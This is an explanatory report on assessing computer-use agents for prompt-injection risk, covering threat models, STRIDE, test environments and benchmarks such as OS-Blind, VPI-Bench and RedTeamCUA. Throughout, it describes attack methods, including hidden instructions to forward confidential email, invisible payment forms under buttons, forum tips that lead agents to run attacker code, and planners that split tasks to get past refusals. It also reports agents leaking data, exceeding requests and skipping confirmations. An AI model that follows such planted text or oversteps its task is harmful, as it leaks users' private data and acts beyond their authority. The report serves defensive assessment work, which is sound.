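# Assessing the Risk of AI Models That Operate Computers, and Rating the Severity of Prompt-Injection Vulnerabilities

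## What a computer-use agent is and how planted text can redirect it

A computer-use agent is a language model, together with the software around it, that operates a computer much as a person does. It reads the screen, clicks, types, scrolls and runs commands. Several large AI developers now offer one. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) says these agents are attractive because they can work in any application a human can operate, without a special connection to it.

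That reach also creates a security problem. Much of what appears on a screen comes from people other than the user, and a sentence one of them puts in a web page, file or email can change what the agent does next. Security specialists call this prompt injection. Evaluators try to find out how easily it happens and how much damage it can cause.

### The observe-and-act loop

The model operates the computer only through the harness, the software that sends the model observations, carries out its actions and applies permissions. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, compares the harness to hands on the keyboard and mouse.

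A run begins when the harness sends the model the user's task and the available actions. The model often asks for a screenshot first. It then returns an action in a structured form, such as a left click at a position measured in pixels from the top left corner of the screen. The harness performs the click and sends back a new screenshot, which the model uses to choose its next action. The cycle repeats until the model answers without requesting an action or the harness reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

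Computer-use agents differ in ways that matter for security. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for the company's Claude models, lists 17 actions and allows the model to return several at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. A complete operation can therefore finish in a single round, and Anthropic advises developers who want a human to confirm consequential actions to place the check before each action in the batch. Agents can also receive text instead of screenshots, and OpenAI offers tools that return the text of a web page. Some agents run inside an isolated virtual machine, while others, including one that Anthropic documents for its coding product, work on the user's own desktop in applications the user has approved.

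A computer-use agent usually acts with the user's authority. In *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025) describe a typical session in which the user has already signed in and no application asks for a password again between tasks. They also point out that the services the agent uses cannot reliably distinguish its clicks from the user's, which makes incidents hard to reconstruct.

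### A mailbox, a file store and one email from outside

For example, an agent might work in a user's signed-in mailbox and file store. The user's only request is to summarise the supplier emails. One of those emails, from an outside sender, contains an instruction among its ordinary sentences to send a confidential contract from the file store to an outside address.

The text reaches the model as soon as the agent opens the message. If the model treats it as information, the summary may mention an odd request and nothing else happens. If the model treats it as an instruction, the agent spends the next few rounds of the loop opening the file store, finding the contract, attaching it to a new message and pressing send, and then returns to the summary. The user could properly have asked for each of those steps, and a user who reads only the summary may notice nothing.

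The case resembles an example that Anthropic uses in a post on the robustness of its model Claude Opus 4.5. In that example, a supposed vendor inquiry contains instructions in white text, invisible to the user, that direct the agent to forward confidential emails to an external address before it drafts the replies the user wanted. The case here also has the three features that Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", considers dangerous in combination (simonw, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). The agent has access to private data, takes in content that a stranger can write, and can send information out. If it could not send information out, the planted instruction could still spoil the summary, but the agent could not leak the contract.

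### Why the user and the stranger share a channel

The user's request and the stranger's email reach the model by the same route. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent keeps all its inputs in a single context memory: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and whatever the tools return. Markers separate these parts. In Anthropic's interface, for instance, a screenshot goes back to the model inside a "user" message, labelled as a tool result. The label records where the content came from, but nothing in the model's construction forces it to treat labelled content only as data.

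Older systems had this problem, and engineers largely solved it. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) compares it to a flaw in the telephone network, which once carried voices and switching commands on the same line, so a caller who whistled the right tone could control the switch. In the 1980s a new standard moved the commands to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. Databases have a similar vulnerability called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data. The remedy is to pass the field's contents to the database in a form it cannot execute.

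David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* against expecting the remedy for SQL injection to work for prompt injection. He argues that a language model has no internal distinction between data and instructions. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Training a model to prioritize some parts of that text makes attacks less likely to succeed, but it does not make the distinction inherent to the technology. He prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges induces to act on their behalf. On this view, designers should assume that the model will sometimes be misled in this way and should limit what it can do.

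*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some direct evidence of how the confusion arises. The researchers wrapped identical passages in different labels, such as "user" and "tool output", and trained a simple classifier to recognise each label from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. The researchers then gave the model text written like a user's request but labelled as tool output. The classifier mostly identified it as user text, so style counted for more than the label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded far more often where this confusion was greatest. The method requires access to a model's internals, which outside researchers lack for most commercial agents, so applying the finding to those agents is an inference.

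Computer use makes the separation even harder. A screenshot combines the mail program's buttons and a stranger's words in one image, with nothing to mark who wrote what. Seip and colleagues propose a strict test for sorting the two: a region of the page counts as user-generated if anyone besides the site's operator can change what it shows. By that test, the "Send" button belongs to the operator, and the subject line and body of every email are user-generated. Actions are ambiguous too. A click is harmless as a type of action, but its effect depends entirely on what is under the cursor.

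Software outside the model can still separate trusted from untrusted content. Seip and colleagues built an agent from two models. One plans and acts but receives only a screenshot with the untrusted regions blacked out, and the other reads those regions but cannot act. The planning model may use a value from the blacked-out regions for an important step only after a check against an independent trusted source. An agent built this way can complete fewer tasks, and the design depends on correct labelling of what is trusted. Many agents rely instead on training and a written rule. OpenAI's guide, for example, tells developers to treat only the user's direct instructions as permission, and to treat emails, web pages and files as untrusted. When the rule is part of the model's instructions, however, the model has to apply it using its own judgement, which is what an injection attacks.

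Prompt injections also appear outside laboratories. Seip and colleagues cite a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses that found about 15,300 injections. That count does not measure how many would work against a current agent.

### Injection, jailbreaks, mistakes and overreach

If the contract leaves the company, the outgoing message looks much the same whatever the cause. An assessor needs to know the cause because the fix depends on it.

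In a direct injection, the attacker is the user. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines it as a case in which a system's main user supplies instructions that are appended to higher-trust ones, such as those of the application's designer. For example, an employee might type a request designed to override the employer's rule against sending contracts outside the company.

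In an indirect injection, the user is honest and the attacker is a third party who can reach the agent only through content it will later take in. The attacker needs what NIST calls "resource control", the ability to modify a document, web page or other source that the model will ingest. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) distinguishes three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent that acts for the user, and an external source that has no right to direct the agent. The supplier email is an indirect injection, and it remains one if the user pastes it into the request without reading it closely, because the classification depends on who wrote the text. OpenAI's guide treats pasted text as third-party content for this reason.

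A jailbreak is an attempt to get around the restrictions on what a model may produce, for example to obtain instructions for making a weapon. NIST classes it as one kind of direct prompting attack, alongside attacks to extract private information or misuse tools. Willison treats jailbreaks and injection as separate issues, and he worries that developers who confuse them will dismiss injection as a matter of embarrassing outputs. His distinction is more useful for computer-use agents. The instruction in the supplier email is to send a contract, which is everyday office work that a model would not ordinarily refuse, so a model that resists jailbreaks well may still follow it.

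Two further cases need no attacker. The first is an honest mistake, in which the agent fails to carry out what the user meant. A Google paper by Díaz, Kern and Olive, which simonw quotes, gives the example of a request to "email Mike about the project update", where the agent picks the wrong Mike and discloses sensitive information to him. The second is overreach, in which the model takes an action beyond its instructions. Suppose no email contains a planted instruction, but after writing the summary the agent sends a supplier the contract, unasked, to clear up a question about prices. OS-Harm, a set of safety tests for computer-use agents that Seip and colleagues cite, makes much the same division, with separate tasks for misuse, injection and misbehaviour by the model.

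As a control to help separate these causes, the assessor repeats the task without the planted sentence. If the agent still sends the contract at the same rate, the sentence was not the cause.

### Vulnerability, severity, likelihood and risk

Security assessments rest on four terms that everyday speech tends to run together.

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets an attacker cause an effect the system's owner did not permit. In the mailbox example, the vulnerability is the combination of a model that may follow a stranger's instruction and a harness that lets the model send the resulting message.

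Severity is how much harm a vulnerability can do if someone exploits it, and most scales adjust it for how hard exploitation is. It describes the flaw, so it doesn't depend on how many people are currently trying to exploit it.

Likelihood is the chance that the harm occurs in a given deployment over a stated period. It depends on how often outsiders' text reaches the agent, how many attackers try, and what share of attempts succeed.

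Risk combines the severity of a harm with the likelihood that it occurs in a given deployment. The same flaw is riskier when a mailbox accepts messages from anyone than when it accepts them only from colleagues.

The most common mistake is to treat an attack's success rate in testing as its likelihood in real use. If an attack works in one test run out of fifty, that is the success rate once a hostile email has arrived and the agent has opened it. The likelihood also depends on how often such emails arrive. Severity needs a separate estimate. David C suggests a useful upper bound on severity, which is the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

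### Who assesses, and in what order

Four kinds of assessor do this work. The developer's own team has the closest access to the model and its safeguards, and can test before release. Anthropic, for instance, describes an internal red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) that continuously probes its browser agent. A contracted red team consists of people who did not build the product, working on terms the developer sets. A government institute can work with several developers at once. The UK AI Security Institute, together with OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta, helped design the public competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). Eight of the competition's 41 scenarios involved computer use. An independent researcher usually tests the released product, with less knowledge of its internals but more freedom to choose a target.

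The work follows the same order for any of them, since each step needs the result of the one before. The assessor first writes a threat model, which states what must be protected, from whom, through which entry points and under which assumptions. The threat model determines the test environment, which has to contain those assets and entry points without exposing real ones. The assessor then measures the agent's behavior over repeated attempts, because the same email may redirect the agent in one run and not in another. Next, the assessor scores the severity of the vulnerabilities found and combines that score with the likelihood in a particular deployment to reach a risk rating. Finally, the assessor reports each finding to the developer in enough detail for its engineers to reproduce and fix it.

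## What the assessment must protect, and from whom

An assessor needs a threat model that defines what counts as harm before judging whether a test run went wrong. An email sent by the mailbox agent may be the task itself, a nuisance or a leak, depending on its contents and recipient. Writing the threat model takes more work for a computer-use agent than for a chatbot, because the agent can reach nearly everything the user can.

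### Assets

The list of assets starts with everything the agent can open or change during a session, whether or not the task requires it. Summarising the supplier emails requires only those emails, but the agent can also access every other message and the whole file store, and can write to people in the user's name.

The assessment should list credentials separately, because someone who holds a valid access token may be able to act as the user long after the agent has stopped. Jones and colleagues include stealing these tokens among the attacker goals they consider. The assessment should also cover money, wherever a signed-in account can pay for something, and other people's data, since a mailbox holds years of messages from colleagues and customers who never agreed to let an agent read them. Jones and colleagues add two assets that a conventional inventory would probably omit. One is the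 agent's persistent memory, where a planted false preference can affect a task a month later. The other is the model's written reasoning, which may contain file names, plans and guesses about the user.

Security specialists classify harm to an asset as a loss of confidentiality (the wrong person reads it), integrity (the wrong person changes it, or changes what the agent does) or availability (the user can no longer use it). Of the 37 papers on prompt-injection attacks that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 30 studied attacks on integrity, four on confidentiality and two on availability, for instance by disrupting the model's reasoning. None of the 41 defences they reviewed protects availability. An assessor who lists assets from the literature alone may therefore omit the agent's running time and cost.

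### Entry points and trust boundaries

An entry point is any place where someone other than the user can put content that the agent will take in. Jones and colleagues list web pages, linked files, interface layout and tool output, including error messages and file listings. The screen is also an entry point, because an agent that works from screenshots reads words inside images and pop-up hints, which bypass a filter that checks only text. Memory can be an entry point too, because content saved in one session returns in another.

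The service an agent uses may itself be hostile. Many designs trust a website's operator and distrust only what visitors post there. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* covers providers that write the injection themselves and present it as a preference the user saved earlier or as a message from the platform. How well such false claims work depends on the model. In tests reported in *CounterSteer* (2026), one model complied more often as the claimed authority rose, while two others complied most at a level below the highest. A tester who tries only the highest level of authority could therefore underestimate the attacker.

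A trust boundary is a point where content or control passes between parties with different rights. The supplier's text crosses a first boundary when it enters the mailbox and a second when the harness puts it in the model's context. The model's chosen action crosses a third when the harness carries it out, and an outgoing message crosses a fourth when it leaves the company.

Confirmation prompts are often not a security boundary. In the agents that Jones and colleagues describe, the model typically judges which actions are sensitive enough to require the user's approval, so text that misleads the model can also keep the prompt from appearing. A harness rule that holds every message to a new address until the user approves it does not depend on the model's judgement. The threat model should record which kind of check the agent has.

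### Actions that cannot be undone

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, lists side effects that an agent should minimize. They include spending money, sending emails, deleting files, widening permissions and making web requests that contain sensitive data.

Web requests need particular attention because they can send data out while appearing only to read. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asking about a tax credit has told the model their social security number, and a web page recommends a link whose address has a place for that number. Opening the link with the number filled in would send it to whoever runs the site, even if the agent never pressed a "submit" button. For the same reason, an agent that is blocked from sending email could still leak the contents of a mailbox if it can open web addresses.

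Whether an action can be undone also depends on how the agent carries out the job. An agent clearing out old promotional emails can archive them, so the user can recover any that mattered. If it deletes them, a mistake may be permanent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives a starting list of steps that should always wait for a person: payments, credential use, data exports, access changes and destructive operations.

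### What the attacker can write, see and repeat

Jones and colleagues assume a remote attacker who controls some of the content the agent processes but cannot alter the model or break into the platform that runs it. This assumption fits the supplier in the mailbox example, who can only write an email. The assessor still has to specify how much the attacker can write. An attacker who controls a whole website can write more than one who can only comment on someone else's page, and can also change the site while the agent is using it. The assessor should not assume that the user would notice planted text, since the attacker disguised or hid it in 27 of the 37 attack papers in Wang and colleagues' review.

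How quickly attackers learn depends on what they can see. In nine of the 37 papers, the attacker had access to the model's internals. In the other 28, the attacker relied on what an outsider could observe, such as the model's answers, whether the attack succeeded, or the visible effects of the agent's actions. The supplier sees very little. If the contract arrives, the attack worked, but if nothing arrives, the supplier cannot tell whether the agent ignored the instruction or never opened the email.

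The supplier can make up for that poor view by sending many emails. If the agent is sold publicly, the supplier can also buy access, set up their own mailbox and test emails there while watching the whole screen. Fourteen of the 37 papers used automated search to find effective wording. An assessor who permits only one handwritten attempt per task is assuming a weak attacker, and the report of the results should say so.

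### Three sources of harm and their tests

Misuse by the user, injection by a third party and the agent's own mistakes on harmless requests need separate tests, because the tester changes something different in each. To test misuse, the tester writes a harmful request and leaves the environment clean. To test injection, the tester writes a harmless request and plants a command in the environment. To test the agent's own mistakes, the tester writes a harmless request, plants no command and builds the hazard into the situation. For example, the user might ask the agent to forward an email thread, forgetting that a password appears further down.

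Good results on misuse tests are poor evidence that a model will act safely when the request is harmless. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmless requests to state the harmful aim openly, and the rate of harm dropped substantially. The models were better at recognising harm stated in the request than harm that arose from the situation.

Their benchmark, OS-Blind, has 300 hand-written tasks set in a virtual Linux desktop. They fall into 12 categories and two groups. In 159 tasks the danger is already in the environment, such as a phishing site, a scam email or a deceptive pop-up. In the other 141 the task looks normal but carrying it out causes harm, as when the agent forwards a document containing confidential credentials to an outsider. The researchers ran each task three times and counted it as a successful attack if any run ended in actual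 harm. Entering personal details on a phishing site counted as harm, but just visiting the site did not. A language model judged all but the pop-up tasks, and its verdicts agreed closely with human experts' for the two systems the researchers checked.

| Agent | Danger in the environment (159 tasks) | Harm from carrying out the task (141 tasks) | All 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six open-source agents | 96.2–100% | 90.1–98.6% | Above 90% |
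| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 62.4% | 73.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 54.7% | 40.4% | 48.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, taking steps from a GPT-5 planner | 93.1% | 92.2% | 92.7% |

The headline rates count a task as failed if the model caused harm in at least one of three runs, so they are higher than the chance of harm in a single run. Claude 4.5 Opus failed 48% of tasks by this measure, but it caused harm in all three runs on about 30% (89 tasks). The "harmless request" tasks also involve a good deal of hostile activity. The phishing sites and pop-ups are the work of an attacker, and even the second group includes malware and malicious code. Data exfiltration, with 25 tasks, is the category closest to a leak without an attacker, and there Sonnet caused harm in 92% of tasks and Opus in 44%. These models date from 2025, so the rates should not be applied to newer agents.

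The failures suggest what to test. Sometimes the agent read a project's introductory file, trusted it and ran the setup script without opening the script. In other cases it looked and saw no reason to stop. Opus read abusive messages word for word and then forwarded them, apparently seeing a difference between passing them on and writing them. Some assessors might call that obedience to the user, so the result depends heavily on how harm is defined. A third group involved disguise, such as a fake system dialog that Sonnet accepted and Opus recognised as fake.

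When the Claude models refused a task, they almost always did so at the first step, and they rarely refused once they had started. When a separate planner split the job into small steps, the model carrying them out no longer recognised the job's purpose. Ding and colleagues gave Sonnet the planner's list of steps in place of the original request for 43 tasks it had refused when working alone, and the rate of harm rose from 27.9% to 79.1%. A threat model should therefore record which component receives the user's whole request.

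### Seven classes of vulnerability

Jones and colleagues at Microsoft identified seven classes of risk by attacking working agents, chiefly OpenAI's Operator. Two classes cover ways to manipulate the agent, through a deceptive interface or through instructions in planted text. Two more cover failed controls, where the agent skips a human approval step, or acts with the user's full identity and exceeds what the user meant to delegate. The other three cover results, where the attacker's code runs on the machine, the model's private reasoning leaks, or the agent spreads false or private information.

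The researchers treat the seven classes as parallel and do not group them this way. The difference matters when an assessor counts findings, because one attack can involve several classes. For example, the researchers assign their first case study to four.

In that case, the user asks the agent to enter a blog and summarise the latest post. The page shows a single button, but an invisible payment form from another site lies in exactly the same spot. When the agent clicks the button, it submits the form from the user's signed-in session. The model acted on a picture of the page that did not match what the click would do, although nobody had given it a false instruction. Jones and colleagues relate this to an older class of flaw in which a program checks something, then uses it after it has changed.

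The second case begins with a forum post disguised as a helpful tip. It leads the agent through ordinary steps, such as installing a browser application, saving files and opening a download, until the attacker's code runs inside the agent's container. Each step looks innocent, so a check that examines one action at a time may pass them all. In the third case, the agent wrote its private reasoning into a desktop file whose name suggested that only administrators could read it.

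The case studies show that these attacks were possible, but the paper gives no success rates. OpenAI has since added mitigations. The researchers found similar weaknesses in other agents but keep the details of those systems confidential, so outsiders cannot check how general the problem is. The third case also departs from the paper's threat model, because the researchers altered the function that logs the model's reasoning, which a remote attacker without access to the platform could not do. An assessor should score that finding separately, as a risk from a careless or malicious developer.

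### What STRIDE catches and what it misses

Software engineers often use a checklist called STRIDE to look for threats. They diagram how data moves through a system and consider six kinds of threat at each trust boundary: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (leaving no proof of who did what), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights that nobody granted).

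The checklist works reasonably well on the mailbox. Spoofing covers an email made to look as if it came from the finance department. Tampering covers a false entry in the agent's memory, and repudiation covers the difficulty of telling the agent's clicks from the user's. The leaked contract is information disclosure, and an agent stuck in a loop is denial of service.

The injection itself is harder to place. The supplier may write under their own name, and the email may arrive unaltered through the intended channel. The agent has permission to open the contract and send messages. No component has broken a rule that the diagram shows, because the fault lies in how the model reads the text.

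Of the STRIDE categories, elevation of privilege comes closest to describing indirect injection. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes such injection as a way around authorization, another case of the confused deputy, in which the attacker starts an action and the agent carries it out with the user's authority. According to the paper, limiting the agent's authority, the remedy David C favours, deals with only part of the cause unless designers also track untrusted influence. STRIDE also doesn't help estimate how often a given model will be misled in this way. And because it lists things an adversary might do, it has no natural place for honest mistakes, such as forwarding the wrong thread.

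*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) adapts the checklist to AI systems. Spoofing becomes impersonating a model, tampering becomes poisoning data or models, and repudiation becomes losing the records that link an output to its source. Information disclosure becomes recovering training data, denial of service becomes exhausting computing resources, and elevation of privilege becomes "alignment bypass", such as a jailbreak.

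Some of these substitutions are too narrow for a computer-use agent. A contract that the agent leaks by email was never in the training data. Sending it need not violate the model's safety training, although Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz do classify indirect injection as alignment bypass. An assessor would do better to keep the original six meanings and add the new ones. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's practice of marking "probabilistic trust boundaries" on the diagram is more directly useful, because it can show where a safeguard depends on how a model happens to respond.

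The full method has six phases: defining the scope, discovering assets, modelling threats, assessing vulnerabilities, penetration testing, and reporting with prioritized remedies. It scores each threat by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5.

| Scale | Lowest and highest values | Bands for the product |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 1: needs significant resources and has no public tools; 5: automated tools exist and little expertise is needed | 20 or more: critical; 12–19: high |
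| Impact | 1: slightly worse output; 5: leaked personal data or a complete bypass of safety measures | 6–11: medium; 5 or less: low |

Likelihood here means how easy the attack is. It does not include how often hostile emails reach a particular mailbox, so the product is closer to a severity score than to a measure of a deployment's risk.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried the method on one chatbot, built on Llama-3-8b, that read customer emails in a sandbox. They ran 50 attack prompts three times each. Attacks succeeded 80% of the time before they added defences and 15% afterwards, and the score for indirect injection fell from 20 (4 × 5) to 10 (2 × 5). Lowering the likelihood from 4 to 2 was a judgement, because the written scale covers tools and expertise and has no rule for converting a success rate. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that two assessors might score the same threat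 differently. Some of the rates also appear to be rounded, because each category had 10 prompts and 30 runs, and 85% of either is not a whole number. The method does not yet cover attacks through images, so it leaves out much of what a computer-use agent sees.

### When the user says to follow the document

A harder case for any threat model is one where the user gives a document authority to instruct the agent. Suppose the user tells the mailbox agent to follow every instruction in the supplier's onboarding document, and one of them is to send the confidential contract. That instruction is hostile, but the user did tell the agent to follow the document.

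Such requests are common in legitimate work. *AgentArmor* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to deploy software by following its README file, and calls the pattern "transfer execution". Wang and colleagues call the hostile version "delegation exploitation". They judge that 34 of the 41 defences they reviewed cannot support tasks that depend on what the agent reads during the task, because those defences accept only the user's prompt as a source of instructions.

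Some researchers put delegation outside the problem. *CounterSteer* describes a defence that suppresses injected instructions by adjusting a model's internal activity. The internal pattern that the defence targets was weak or absent when the user had granted the document authority. The paper treats compliance in that case as consistent with the roles and excludes it from the defence's scope. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) reports that every attack that got past its defence involved a model explicitly told to treat the data as instructions. It compares this to a programmer running whatever code a stranger submits, which implies that the mistake lies with whoever told the model to do so.

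The developers' rules hold the agent to a stricter standard. Anthropic says in its published guidance for Claude that instructions inside documents, emails and tool results are information, which Claude should weigh in light of what its principals (the parties it acts for) want. OpenAI allows a user to delegate authority to a document, but says the model should follow only instructions that are clearly intended and low in risk, ignore those unrelated to the task, and ask when an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects. In one of its examples, which is almost exactly this case, a user asks the model to apply the security procedures on a company wiki, and an attacker has altered the page so that it also calls for switching off two-factor authentication and giving outsiders administrative access. The model should stop and ask the user to confirm.

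The wiki example is an injection in the full sense, because the user delegated authority to the IT department and the attacker took its place. The supplier's document is less clear, because the user did choose to trust the supplier. But permission to complete an onboarding process doesn't cover everything the supplier might ask for. It covers a request for the company's address, but not one for an unrelated confidential contract. If the agent follows the second request, that is a successful injection, which the delegation made easier. An intermediate case is a request for a document that the supplier could plausibly need but intends to misuse. The supplier has then deceived the user as much as the agent, and a careful human assistant might comply too.

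The assessor should therefore classify the attack by who wrote the text, record the delegation as a condition of the test, and judge each action against the purpose the user gave. The test also needs a harmless version of the document, so that an agent cannot pass by refusing every instruction it reads. Wang and colleagues saw this happen when they tested GPT-4o-mini with a defence called Progent. Almost no delegation attacks succeeded, but the agent's score for useful work with no attack present fell below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

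Adding a written exception to the user's request is not a reliable fix. In a test reported in *Semantic Overlays*, a model was told to follow a procedure and never to produce a certain string, but following the procedure would produce that string. Results across six nearly identical versions of the test split four to two. Separate permissions protect more reliably. In the design that *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes, permission to read a document does not include permission to act on another resource. A hostile document cannot make a coding agent change a repository unless someone has separately delegated access to it. A mailbox agent built this way could read the supplier's document, but it would need a separate permission to send anything from the file store.

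### The threat model for the mailbox

The threat model for the original task of summarising the supplier emails fits in a short table. In this model, failure depends on what reaches an outsider, whether the cause is a malicious user, a planted sentence or a mistake.

| Element | Mailbox example |
|---|---|
| Access the task needs | Reading the supplier emails |
| Access the agent has | Reading all mail, opening the file store, sending messages, opening web addresses |
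| Assets | The contract and other files; other people's messages; the user's sign-in and good name; the agent's memory and running time |
| Entry points | Subject lines, bodies and attachments of outside emails; linked pages; shared files; error messages; stored memory |
| Trust boundaries | Sender to mailbox; email text to model; model's choice to harness; harness to outside recipients and websites |
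| Actions that cannot be undone | Sending a message; opening an address that contains private data; permanent deletion |
| What the attacker can write | Emails and attachments, including hidden text and false claims of authority |
| What the attacker can see | Whether the contract or a reply arrives; the whole screen when rehearsing on their own copy of the agent |
| What the attacker can repeat | Emails until someone blocks the sender; rehearsals without limit |
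| What the attacker cannot do | Change the model or harness; sign in as the user |
| Separate tests | The user asks for a leak; an email contains a planted instruction; a harmless request involves a thread with private data; the user tells the agent to follow a supplier's document |
| Failure | Private data reaches anyone the user did not knowingly approve |

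## Choosing and containing the test environment

Once the threat model is written, the assessor can test the agent on a mailbox that contains a hostile email. A real mailbox gives the most convincing evidence, but the agent could leak a real contract from it. A crude imitation avoids that risk but may reveal little about how the agent would act in an office. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes this trade-off between control and realism as a core difficulty in testing computer-use agents.

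### Four kinds of environment

Most tests use one of four kinds of environment, or a mixture of them.

| Environment | What it can show | What it misses | Cost | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tool calls | Whether the model follows planted text once it has read it | Reading a screen, finding the page, completing a long attack | Lowest; many runs are practical | Almost none |
| Replica websites and virtual machines | The whole attack, up to a changed file or a sent message | Safeguards that exist only in the real product; details the replica lacks | Building, maintaining and resetting the copies | Small, if the network is closed |
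| Real product with test accounts | The agent as customers receive it | Internal settings; changes the developer makes between runs | Account set-up, usage fees, slower resets | Messages or files can reach strangers |
| Live internet | Behaviour amid real, changing content | Repeatability; often the cause of a failure | Little to build, much to supervise | Damage to real people and systems |

With simulated tool calls, a program gives the model text labelled as a tool's output, such as the contents of an email. The model replies with its next action. The program records the reply or updates a simple imitation of the mailbox, and nothing happens outside the test. The assessor can quickly check whether a given wording influences the model. But the agent never has to find the message in a crowded inbox or click through a file store to reach a contract, so the test does not show whether the agent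 would complete the attack.

A replica is a working copy of a website or desktop. A replica desktop usually runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the tester can restore to a saved state after every run. A container is a lighter way to isolate a program and the files it needs. Testers sometimes have to alter the agent to fit the replica. Liao and colleagues used OSWorld, an existing desktop test environment that did not accept the action format of several commercial agents, so they had a second model, GPT-4o, translate each action. The agents they tested were therefore close to the commercial products but not identical to them.

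Testing the real product avoids that problem and includes any safeguards the developer has added. The tester can sign in with test accounts, but the services are real, so a message the agent sends to the wrong address reaches a stranger.

Tests on the live internet include content that the testers did not prepare and that changes from day to day. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 23 recorded failures on AssistantBench, a set of tasks on the open web. In five, the task itself was broken, for instance because a search engine no longer worked or a page required proof that the visitor was human.

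An assessor with a limited budget can use simulated calls to screen many wordings, run the promising ones in a replica, and keep the real product for a few confirming runs. Testing the mailbox case rarely requires the live internet, because the supplier's email, the contract and the outside address can all be set up in a replica.

### How VPI-Bench is built and scored

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a fixed way of scoring them. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) introduces one for visual prompt injection, in which the planted instruction is visible on the page. The same text is in the page's code, so agents that read the code instead of the screen also encounter it.

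VPI-Bench has 306 test cases, each with its own hosted web page. Imitations of Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News each account for about a quarter of the cases, an email client for 15% and Messenger for 7.5%. The researchers made the shopping, travel and news pages from real screenshots and put the attacks in pop-ups. In the email and Messenger cases, the attack arrives as a message, as it would in practice.

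Each case consists of a harmless user request, a page address, a list of set-up commands and the attacker's goal, which only the scorers see. The set-up commands supply whatever the attack needs, such as a mock file of bank details if the planted text contains a request for one. About 72% of the cases require access to the computer itself, and the rest need only a browser. More than half of all cases combine an unauthorised action with a leak of private information.

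In VPI-Bench, the researchers ran the desktop agents in a Docker container that they reset automatically between tests. They ran the browser agents directly on a local machine, with a real Google Drive account created for an invented user. The test also used replica web pages. After the agent dealt with a pop-up, the page sent it on to the actual website. Connecting to the real cloud service and websites makes the test more lifelike, but it also leaves a path to systems that the researchers do not control.

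Three language models read the record of each run and vote on whether the agent attempted the malicious task and whether it completed it. The majority vote matched human labels 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for completion. Attempt and completion rates can differ widely. The desktop version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 59.4% of the attacks on the Booking.com pages and completed 36.7%, while on email it attempted 38.5% and completed 37.2%.

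The user's request also greatly affects how often an agent attempts the planted task. When Cao and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the email platform, it did so in 96.67% of cases when the user asked for replies to harmless emails, but in 16.67% when the user asked only for summaries. Cao and colleagues suggest that an instruction to send something seems more plausible to an agent that is already writing messages. The supplier example uses a summary request, so an assessor who tested only that could badly underestimate the risk to a user who also asks the agent for replies.

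The benchmark is less suited to comparing browser agents with desktop agents. Attack success rates reached 100% for some browser agents but only about 51% for desktop agents, and Cao and colleagues attribute the difference partly to defences in Anthropic's desktop software. However, the two groups faced different test cases through different harnesses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the researchers tested in both settings, completed far more attacks in the browser than on the desktop for the Amazon pages (100% against 31.7%), but far fewer for Messenger (16.7% against 46.2%). Defences alone cannot explain the difference, because its direction varies between the two platforms.

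### RedTeamCUA and the starting point of a test

Some attacks begin on a website and do their damage on the user's own machine. To test these, Liao and colleagues connected a virtual Ubuntu desktop to self-hosted copies of a file-sharing site, a discussion forum and a workplace chat system. OSWorld's browser can normally visit any live site, and the copies gave the agents a safer alternative.

The benchmark built on this environment pairs each of nine harmless tasks, such as installing software, with each of 24 attacker goals. Each pair has four versions, because the user request can be vague or detailed and the injection can be written in ordinary language or as code. This makes 864 examples. Scripts insert the planted text directly into a site's database, so every run starts from the same state. The attacker can write only where an ordinary user could, such as in a forum comment or a shared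 file. The planted text follows one general template, so the attacker is fairly weak.

In early trials, GPT-4o often failed to reach the page containing the injection. Such a run looks safe even though the agent never faced the attack. Liao and colleagues therefore start most tests with that page already open, then rerun some from the beginning of the task. For the reruns, they chose 50 examples on which attacks had succeeded most often, so the rates below are much higher than the benchmark's averages.

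| Agent | Starting at the hostile page | Starting at the beginning of the task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Operator | 46% | 10% |
| Operator, with every confirmation approved | 94% | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 50% |

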